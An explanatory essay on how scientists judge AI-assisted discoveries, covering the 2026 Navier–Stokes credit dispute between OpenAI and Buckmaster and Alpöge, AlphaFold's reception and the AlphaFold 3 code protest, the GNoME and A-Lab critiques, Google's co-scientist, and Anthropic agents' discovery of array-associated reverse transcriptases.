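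Few people were trying to use a force. Since 2013, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most researchers had used computers to look for a likely blow-up and then tried to prove that the numerical errors didn't matter. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needed no computer. By 2023, he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had proved a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough force.

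Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the method with an abstract equation N(u) = f, where f is the force and N(u) collects all the terms that involve the flow u. The method starts from a smooth flow and adds a correction that varies much more rapidly in space. The correction is chosen to change the flow noticeably while barely changing N(u), and therefore the force. Repeating this with ever finer corrections makes the flow blow up in the limit, but the force stays smooth only if its changes shrink fast enough from step to step. Buckmaster and Alpöge found a variant that keeps the force smooth for the Euler equations, and Tao thought it would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes.

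### From August to 8 September

Buckmaster describes his work with Alpöge as a purely personal collaboration, with no agreement between New York University and Anthropic. The pair used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and made slow progress for most of the year. Buckmaster and OpenAI largely agree on the dates of the events that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
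|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for a simpler model, the Boussinesq equation | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen, and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI | The mathematician asks for details and offers computing power |
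| 5 September | | Agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice | Finishes the Lean proof, which took another 17 hours |
| 7 September | Publish their results just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Announces its solution |

OpenAI gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blow-up without any force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. OpenAI reports that the successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once, and that solving the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a word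 or part of one). Company representatives told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*.

The rumour was wrong, at least about Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler equations with a smooth force. They believed they also had a blow-up for Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but Lean had not finished checking it. Even if confirmed, that result would not have won the prize.

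### The calls

Sébastien Bubeck, who handled the talks for OpenAI, began by texting Alpöge an offer of credit. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quotes him as writing that a model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input" and that "all the academic accolades" would go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. He made the offer because he assumed that they had solved the same problem, but Buckmaster then told him on the phone that they had solved Euler.

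The two men give different accounts of what came next. Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two proposals. In one, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write up the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He declined both. He also says that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship".

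Bubeck replied that he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge as an author of his own work. But he says he did remark that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee" when they discussed making Buckmaster the lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. He thought it would be inappropriate for someone from Anthropic to be an author of OpenAI's work. The two accounts therefore conflict less than the headlines suggested. Buckmaster may well have been describing the proposed paper on OpenAI's proof, while Bubeck was denying the more serious charge that he tried to take Alpöge's name off the Euler paper.

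They also disagree about Alpöge's role. Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He adds that Alpöge refused to join any of the meetings, which made Bubeck feel he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. Buckmaster maintains that neither employer was officially involved.

When Buckmaster said at the end of the call that he would go public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says he was responding to "a litany of slander" and that he retracted the remark immediately. He has since apologised for "this extremely poor choice of words". Sam Altman, who as OpenAI's chief executive had an obvious interest in defending his staff, wrote that they had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout".

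Better evidence probably exists. Buckmaster says that another OpenAI mathematician was on both calls, and that colleagues sent Bubeck corrections over an internal chat as he spoke. That mathematician could describe the calls, and OpenAI could release the chat. As of 12 September, no independent inquiry had publicly resolved the disagreement, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

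### Who was first?

Who solved what first is the least disputed question. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve Euler with a smooth force, and they do not claim to have solved the official Navier–Stokes problem before OpenAI. OpenAI was also the first to report blow-up for Euler without a force. The timestamps on the Lean files and the agents' messages could settle any challenge to this order.

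Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working, and in their solution of 20 November the Navier–Stokes equations blow up with no force. They and Matei Coiculescu also released a proof that the Euler equations blow up without a force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the Euler paper as human-readable but says the Navier–Stokes paper still needs work before it is a properly written proof. Both proofs have Lean versions.

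Their new Navier–Stokes proof uses a different method from the one at issue in September. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. This is much closer to what most of the field had been trying for years, so the November proof draws less on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa than OpenAI's proof does.

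The Clay Mathematics Institute has avoided naming a winner. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026) describes the problem as "apparently" settled and leaves credit to the prize rules. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) stands by the principles of those rules, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize money. An award before the end of 2028 looks very unlikely because of the two-year wait after publication.

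### Did ideas leak?

Ideas could have reached OpenAI through rumours or through data. OpenAI admits hearing a rumour, so the important question is how much mathematics the rumour included. Someone who hears that a Millennium problem has been solved learns only that it may be worth trying, unless they also hear that the solution uses a smooth force, which shows them where to look.

Buckmaster became suspicious when Bubeck's colleagues told him that their blow-up used a force. He knew of almost nobody else taking that approach, and he doubted that a model would find it within days from the problem statement alone. But statements C and D are in the official description, and OpenAI says it tried all four statements. The agents could also search a stored copy of the internet, which presumably contained the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. An honest search could easily have led to the same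 approach. OpenAI could largely settle the question by releasing the first prompts with their dates, the number of agents it assigned to each statement, and its staff's messages about the rumour.

The worry about data is harder to resolve. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex, and that OpenAI didn't answer when he asked whether it had trained the new model on them. He stresses that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and that he isn't accusing anyone. A biologist has raised a similar worry about his own chats.

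OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that "de-identified data derived from their usage" helped to improve its models. By 12 September, The Pioneer reports, the company had gone further, saying an investigation had found that the pair's previous two months of Codex prompts could not have influenced the system. That period matters most because it includes the August breakthrough. OpenAI had not published the evidence for this finding, so outsiders could not check it.

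Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, explains that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. A first step would therefore be to find out which accounts and settings the pair used, which they could disclose themselves. TNW also suggests that OpenAI release its agents' logs. Logs would show whether an agent opened a draft, but somebody independent would have to search the training data to find out whether the model had learned from it in training.

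Comparing the proofs can also help, and doesn't require OpenAI's permission. Altman said that the approaches "appear to be different". *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the Euler proofs do differ, but that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar method to the pair's. This is weak evidence of a leak, because both sides could have learned the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. An unusual trick that appeared in both OpenAI's proof and the pair's private drafts, but in nothing published before September, would be much more suspicious. Buckmaster and Alpöge are well placed to look for one.

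### Whom should the papers cite?

If OpenAI's agents learned the method from published papers, those papers deserve the credit, whether or not anything leaked. There is unusual agreement on this point. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote that the basic idea of the programme was theirs and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

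The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and notes that OpenAI's paper cites them. In its public announcement, OpenAI congratulates Buckmaster and Alpöge but does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa when explaining how the agents found the proof. Far more people will read the announcement than the paper's references.

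Experts can settle most of the credit question by reading the proof and marking which steps come from earlier work. The agents' logs would also record which papers the agents had open. Mathematicians rarely have such a record for human work, and people forget where they picked up an idea or never knew.

Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, declined the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize partly because the institute did not also give it to Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). The institute's rules allow it to include people who did earlier work in an award, so Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could still have a claim to part of the Navier–Stokes prize even though neither finished the proof.

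Martínez-Zoroa took the news well. He said he was very happy for Buckmaster, though it "would have been nice to do this ourselves".

### Is it fair to act on a rumour?

According to Altman, OpenAI started work after rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem, because "we were curious if ours could do it too". Starting for that reason can be unfair even if nothing leaked and every citation is correct.

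OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Nobody owns an open problem, and mathematicians have long worked harder on a question after hearing that someone was close to an answer. The company did not single out Buckmaster's topic at first, and it offered a joint announcement once it had a proof. Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that a full solution looked feasible in the near future, so OpenAI may have brought it forward by only weeks or months.

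The case against OpenAI is mostly about its scale and who its customers are. Two mathematicians were spending weeks making a machine's proof readable when OpenAI heard of their progress, or a garbled version of it, and put thousands of agents on the problem. They felt they had to publish early. Buckmaster, one of the two, said their Euler paper could "only be described as AI slop" and apologised for it. Whoever was to blame for the race, it left readers with a worse paper. Buckmaster was also paying OpenAI for the tools he used, and few scientists have had to worry that the supplier of their instruments would compete with them.

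The emails of 3 September matter more here than the rumour. OpenAI's agents had been working for two days when Buckmaster wrote that he and Alpöge had results they would post shortly, but he didn't name the problem. The reply, as he quotes it, mentions wanting to avoid competing but does not say that OpenAI had agents working on Navier–Stokes. Starting on 1 September seems defensible, but continuing after the 3rd without telling Buckmaster is harder to defend, even though he was also withholding details.

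Evidence about the consequences would help people judge what is fair, though no document can settle the question. The Pioneer suggests that researchers may become less willing to share early ideas or to use commercial tools. A survey could measure how many mathematicians have stopped putting unpublished work into chatbots or talking about unfinished projects at conferences. If many have, acting on rumours harms everyone, including the companies, whose models are trained on what mathematicians publish.

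### Fermat's Last Theorem

In the same month, Anthropic overtook a human project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, without causing a comparable dispute. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, completing the argument with Richard Taylor. Kevin Buzzard's Lean project had five years of funding starting in October 2024, and Anthropic's agents wrote a complete proof in 11 days.

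Buzzard congratulated Anthropic, although he had lost the chance to be first with something he had planned to spend years on. That loss ought to hurt, on Merton's account. But Wiles had already proved the theorem, so neither Buzzard nor the company could claim to have discovered it. Buzzard had also run his project in public, with the plan online and volunteers proving parts of it, so there were no private drafts to leak.

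His good humour is only one person's reaction, and he leads the project and has a permanent post. A student who had hoped to build a thesis on one part of the formal proof might feel differently. Anthropic also owes credit to the volunteers, Buzzard among them, who spent years building Mathlib, because a Lean proof of this size almost certainly relies on it.

Working in public would not have protected Buckmaster and Alpöge in the same way. If they had posted their plan a year earlier, nobody could have accused OpenAI of taking it from Codex, but they might well have lost the Euler result too.

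## Why did biologists accept AlphaFold, and what did they protest about?

Biologists had a similar shock six years before the mathematicians, but argued much less about whether the result was right or who deserved the credit. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 beat every academic group at predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem about 50 years old. Most specialists accepted the result within days. They protested mainly in 2024, because they could not inspect a newer version that they badly wanted to use.

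A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Scientists usually measure the shape by scattering X-rays off a crystal of the protein or by imaging frozen copies with an electron microscope (cryo-EM). Either method can take years, and neither works on some proteins. By 2020 scientists knew of more than 200 million proteins but had measured the shapes of only about 170,000. A program that could determine the shape from the order of the amino acids would save them a great deal of work.

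### A contest with hidden answers

Scientists had been writing programs to predict protein structures since the 1980s. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, the programs tended not to work as their papers claimed when other people tried them on other proteins. John Moult, a structural biologist at the University of Maryland, helped start a contest in 1994 to bring more rigour to the field. The contest, called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), takes place every two years.

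The organisers ask laboratories for protein structures that have not been made public and that the laboratories have just measured or are about to measure. They send the amino-acid sequences to the teams, which usually have three weeks to return predicted structures. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that 97 groups from 19 countries took part in 2020.

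The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. An assessor lays the prediction over the measured structure and calculates the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1 ångström of its measured position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the distance between neighbouring atoms. The assessor does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, then averages the four percentages to get the score. A random guess scores about 20, and a prediction with a roughly correct overall fold scores about 50. A prediction that scores above 90 is about as accurate as an experiment.

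Under these rules, a team cannot adjust its program to fit the answers or mark its own work. Few claims in biology are tested this way, and biologists have disputed a more recent molecular biology finding by Claude.

### The academics lose

DeepMind first entered the CASP contest in 2018 and won. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist now at Columbia University, had also entered a method, which did badly. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he calculated that the field had advanced about twice as far as it usually did between contests. He thought DeepMind's results would have been much less convincing outside CASP.

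The first AlphaFold used an idea that academic groups had developed over the previous seven years. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins suggests which parts of the chain lie close together. DeepMind's program estimated how likely each possible distance was between every pair of amino acids, then looked for the shape that best fitted all the estimates. Jinbo Xu, an academic, had independently begun to predict distances, though he used only the most likely distance for each pair.

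AlQuraishi described "existential angst" among the academics at the conference. At first they feared that DeepMind had found some brilliant insight, then they felt relieved that its ideas were familiar, and then they played down its success somewhat by crediting Google's money. He found it ironic that people who had "bet their careers on trying to obsolete crystallographers" now worried about becoming obsolete themselves.

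He blamed his own profession more than the company. Research groups guarded their methods until each contest was over, so the field shared its ideas only once every two years. He believed that two academic groups, Xu's and Yang Zhang's, had together known enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. He criticized drug companies even more harshly for leaving a problem so close to their business to an outsider.

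In 2020, when AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median score would be about 80, but it was 92.4. He wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the end of the decade. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that about two thirds of the targets scored above 90, and that another group did better than AlphaFold 2 on only four. For one small protein, the best predictions fitted the raw measurements better than the experimenters' structure did.

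The organisers were so surprised that they wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, gave DeepMind a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to solve for ten years. His team then used AlphaFold's prediction to interpret its old X-ray data in half an hour. The prediction could not have come from a leaked answer, because nobody had solved the structure before.

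Moult told the conference that AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the problem. AlQuraishi later recalled in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) that he was in shock and many people were in denial. But in his essay at the time, he noted that the structure predictors, who had the most to lose, agreed more than anyone else that the advance was real. Bernard Barber's work on resistance might suggest the opposite. The predictors had spent 26 years agreeing on how to judge a method, so rejecting the test when an outsider passed it would have been awkward.

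### What "solved" meant

Critics objected more to the headlines than to the scores. Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues call the result a solution "at least for single proteins", and point out that most proteins work in groups or with other molecules. AlphaFold 2 also predicted only the final shape, not how the chain reaches it, which is what "protein folding" literally means. Chemistry World raised a further doubt in an article titled *Predicting protein structure doesn’t necessarily say much about function*.

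AlQuraishi still thought it was fair to call the problem "solved". Before AlphaFold 2, nobody knew whether a solution was a year or a century away, and he expected most of the remaining work to be hard engineering. Two years later, Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022) agreed with him in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*.

AlQuraishi's one complaint about DeepMind was that its 2020 talk gave almost no detail about its method, though in 2018 its staff had explained enough for other groups to copy it. He warned that the lack of detail could "poison the well of goodwill". DeepMind published the method and the code in the summer of 2021. By then Minkyung Baek and her colleagues at the University of Washington had built a similarly capable program, RoseTTAFold, with only a rough idea of how AlphaFold 2 worked, as Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science’s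 next frontiers* reports. DeepMind also put its predictions online with the European Bioinformatics Institute, and Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million of them for free.

### Can predictions replace experiments?

CASP's measured structures are themselves interpretations, because a crystallographer calculates a map of where the electrons are and then fits a model of the protein into it. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, therefore compared 102 predictions directly with electron maps calculated without using any published model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions averaged 0.56 and the published models 0.86.

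Some of the disagreement came from slight bending of the whole structure, which matters little for many purposes. Errors in the side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out and often carry out the protein's chemistry, can matter more. Among the amino acids that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence, 7% had side chains that clearly contradicted the data. When the researchers compared pairs of crystal structures of the same protein, the figure was 2%. The predictions were no better for amino acids that experimenters had identified as important.

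AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score out of 100. Terwilliger and colleagues found that the score is a useful guide to a prediction's accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error (ångströms) | Share with an error over 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

The median difference between two crystal structures of the same protein was 0.3 ångströms. Only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins are in the top row, partly because many stretches of human protein have no fixed shape to predict.

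Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold's predictions are "exceptionally useful" hypotheses. A biologist who wants to know which family a protein belongs to often needs only the prediction. Someone designing a drug to fit a particular pocket should still measure the structure, especially because AlphaFold 2 did not account for drugs or other small molecules.

### The AlphaFold 3 protest

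AlphaFold 3 was meant to fill that gap. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs, and *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024. The program could predict how proteins fit with DNA, RNA and small molecules. But this time DeepMind did not release the code. Scientists could use the program only through a website, for non-commercial work, and make up to ten predictions a day. They had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not try the program on new drugs of their own, one of the most exciting uses in the paper.

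Within an hour there were "emails flying" between biologists, Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, recalls in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature*, had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. He had told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised version.

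In a letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao, Dunbrack and seven others argued that reviewers could not do their job without the code, and that the limit of ten predictions a day was too low to check the paper's claims. DeepMind had published pseudocode, an outline of the program, but the signatories expected that turning it into working software would take months. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought the paper's level of disclosure suited "an announcement on a company website" rather than a scientific journal.

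After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model for academic use within six months. DeepMind also raised the daily limit to 20. The letter had over 650 signatures by 16 May and more than 1,000 by the end of the month.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision to publish AlphaFold 3 without its code in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal allows exceptions to its code-sharing policy and that its editors consider many factors, including biosecurity. Biosecurity was not a convincing explanation for AlphaFold 3, because John Jumper, who led the work at DeepMind, reportedly said the company had consulted more than 50 experts and found that the benefits far outweighed the marginal risks. His colleague Pushmeet Kohli gave a commercial reason, that DeepMind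 did not want to compromise Isomorphic's drug discovery.

In an editorial on 22 May, *Nature* argued more convincingly that journals should encourage companies to submit their work to peer review, because companies pay for most of the world's research and publish little of it. Some readers agreed that a paper without code was better than a trade secret. AlQuraishi replied that the journal was applying a double standard, since it expects academics to share their code. Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who had signed the letter, pointed to a possible compromise in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (2024). For AlphaMissense, a program that assesses genetic mutations, DeepMind had published the code and held back parts of the trained model.

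DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told fellow researchers that the code was for non-commercial use only, and that they would have to apply for the trained parameters and wait two or three days for approval.

The backlash was against a company's control over who could check and build on AlphaFold 3. Nobody was refusing to use AI, and Wankowicz said that scientists wanted access because AlphaFold 3 was "probably really good science". The Leiden Declaration later made a similar objection in mathematics.

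### Open copies and private successors

AlQuraishi's group set out to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode. Their model, OpenFold3, appeared in October 2025 and came close to matching the original, according to Drug Discovery Online (2025). Anyone can use OpenFold3, including drug companies, whereas DeepMind still limited AlphaFold 3 to academics and nonprofits and had not released its training code. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released another open model, Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a drug will bind to a protein.

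In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a more powerful system, IsoDDE, and kept it entirely to itself. AlQuraishi called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, but complained that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal them. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data explained the improvement and saw the results as a new standard for open models to beat.

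Isomorphic had published its own 27-page technical report rather than a paper in *Nature*, roughly as the letter-writers of 2024 had said a company should if it wanted to keep its methods secret. This avoids the double standard but leaves outsiders with even less to check. In a trade report carried by Patsnap Synapse, a critic named Walters noted that Isomorphic had not explained how it separated its test data from its training data. If the two overlapped, the scores could be too high. A blind test like CASP would address that worry, and Isomorphic could enter one without publishing any code.

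Other developers still share their work. In May 2026, Callaway and Naddaf reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* on an open-source atlas of proteins made with a program called ESMFold2. Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that scientists were not alarmed by the breakup that summer, partly because outsiders were already continuing the team's work.

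### The Nobel prizes

In October 2024, a month before DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, Demis Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. David Baker, who leads the group behind RoseTTAFold, won the other half for designing new proteins. AlQuraishi had written four years earlier that AlphaFold 2 might win DeepMind a Nobel.

The physics prize caused more argument. It went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. The astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard found it hard to see this as a discovery in physics and suspected that the committee had fallen for AI hype. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, thought the winners deserved a Nobel but that the committee had been creative in finding them a category, since there is no prize for computer science. Few critics doubted the importance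 of the research. They were arguing about which field it belonged to, which is boundary work of the kind Gieryn described.

The chemistry prize could have started a fight over credit, because a Nobel Prize can go to at most three people and DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that thousands of experimenters had measured and shared freely. AlQuraishi had acknowledged that publicly funded projects to measure protein structures helped make AlphaFold possible.

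### What happened to the structural biologists?

AlQuraishi predicted in 2020 that AlphaFold would help crystallographers at first, and that demand for their work would begin to fall after three to five years. He was right that it would help them. X-ray detectors record the brightness of scattered rays but not their phase (the relative timing of the waves), which crystallographers need to calculate the electron map. They can borrow the phases from a similar structure, and AlphaFold can now predict such a structure when nobody has measured one. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports many successes with this method, including some where every measured structure had failed.

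There is less evidence of the decline. Drug Discovery Online reports that the makers of OpenFold3 trained it on more than 300,000 experimental structures, compared with the 170,000 or so available to DeepMind in 2020. The two figures may not count the same things, so they cannot give a reliable growth rate, but they suggest that experimenters kept working, though perhaps with fewer people. Figures on jobs and grants would be more informative. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, argue that biology still needs experiments. As crystallographers they have an interest in saying so, but the error rates that Terwilliger and colleagues measured support their argument.

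AlQuraishi was gloomier about his own field of structure prediction, which he said had been "blown to pieces". But academics kept working on it. At the CASP meeting in Rome in late 2026, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026). The team's software runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best result.

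## When do scientists count an AI finding as a discovery?

Biologists could accept AlphaFold quickly because they had agreed on a blind test long before DeepMind passed it, but scientists have no agreed test for discoveries in general. In April 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists were getting "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" from the company's new models. RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) starts from this remark and doubts that experts will easily agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. Materials scientists had by then been disagreeing about that question for more than a year.

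### GNoME and A-Lab

On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two papers about new crystals. In one, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, a neural network that estimates a crystal's energy from its structure. They generated candidate crystals, many by swapping elements in known ones. The network filtered out those likely to break down into other compounds, and the researchers checked the rest with standard quantum-mechanical calculations. This gave them 2.2 million structures, of which about 380,000 were the most promising. DeepMind announced "millions of new materials discovered with deep learning" and said they were equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

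In the other paper, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its targets were compounds that should be stable according to calculations, including DeepMind's. Software trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients and the temperature, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray machine recorded a pattern for each product. Other software worked out from the pattern which compounds the product contained. If less than half of the product was the target compound, A-Lab tried another recipe. The researchers reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

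Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned the A-Lab results on social media within days. In March 2024, he, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop and others published a reanalysis of all 43 products in the paper (two more than the headline figure) and concluded A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that the automated X-ray analysis was often unreliable. They also thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The calculations had assumed that each element sits in its own fixed place in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share places at random, and chemists had already made many of these disordered versions.

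A month later, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed GNoME's list. They found little evidence of compounds that met their "trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". Many of the listed compounds were minor variations on known ones, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which nobody is likely to use in a product. They also objected to the word "material", which they reserve for a substance with a demonstrated use, and suggested "compound" instead. But they thought the method was promising if people who knew about crystals and synthesis were more involved.

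DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736, according to its paper). Ceder accepted that a trained person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than A-Lab's software, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* has since corrected the A-Lab paper. The abstract now reports 36 compounds from 57 targets and no longer calls them novel. This makes it more a paper about automation than about discovery, and the automation was probably the more impressive achievement.

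### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025, Google announced an "AI co-scientist", a group of agents built on its Gemini model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its most famous test came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. He studies pieces of DNA found inside bacteria that can spread from one bacterium to another in a protein shell. The shell needs a tail to inject the DNA into a new host, but the DNA doesn't carry the genes for one and has to take a tail from a virus. Penadés wanted to know how the same pieces had got into so many species of bacteria when most such viruses can infect only a few.

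Penadés's team had spent about a decade on this work and had found, but not yet published, that the shells can take tails from many different viruses, and that each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria. Penadés gave the co-scientist some background and the question. Two days later, it returned several hypotheses with his team's answer at the top. He was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

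News reports compared the two days with the ten years, which was misleading because the team had spent much of the decade on experiments and the co-scientist had done none. *New Scientist* also pointed out that Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 showing that the shells take tails from viruses. The missing step was the idea that the tails could come from viruses that infect different species. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, "but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

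Google's researchers were fairly careful in their own paper, writing that the system "recapitulated unpublished experimental results", though they also called this a parallel discovery made on a computer. The result was quite convincing as a test of whether an AI can come up with a good hypothesis, because Penadés already knew from experiments that the answer was right. For the same reason, it added nothing to what he knew. He was more interested in another of the system's hypotheses, which his team had not considered and decided to investigate.

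### What Claude's agents found

In September 2026, Anthropic went further and claimed that its agents had found something no one had noticed. The claim concerns phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and enzymes called reverse transcriptases. Cells normally copy DNA into RNA, but these enzymes copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend themselves against phages, and biotechnologists use them as tools.

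In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, all employees of Anthropic, explain why they wanted agents for this search. Biologists already use software to find relatives of known systems in DNA databases, but it misses unusual features that nobody told it to look for. A human expert can spot such features but can't read billions of sequences. The researchers wondered whether a language model could spot them at that scale.

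*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new reverse transcriptase systems. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks during the search. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

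The result Anthropic announced came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and 3 to 21 copies of a stretch of DNA about 200 letters long. The enzymes come from jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes.

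The pattern resembles CRISPR, a system that many bacteria use against phages. In CRISPR, short repeats alternate with pieces of DNA from past invaders. The bacterium copies these pieces into RNA guides, which lead a protein to matching DNA, which the protein cuts. Biologists turned this into a gene-editing tool by writing their own guides. ART has none of CRISPR's cutting proteins. But Constantin reports Anthropic's argument that the few other systems with ART's combination of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA, so the resemblance makes it reasonable to study ART further.

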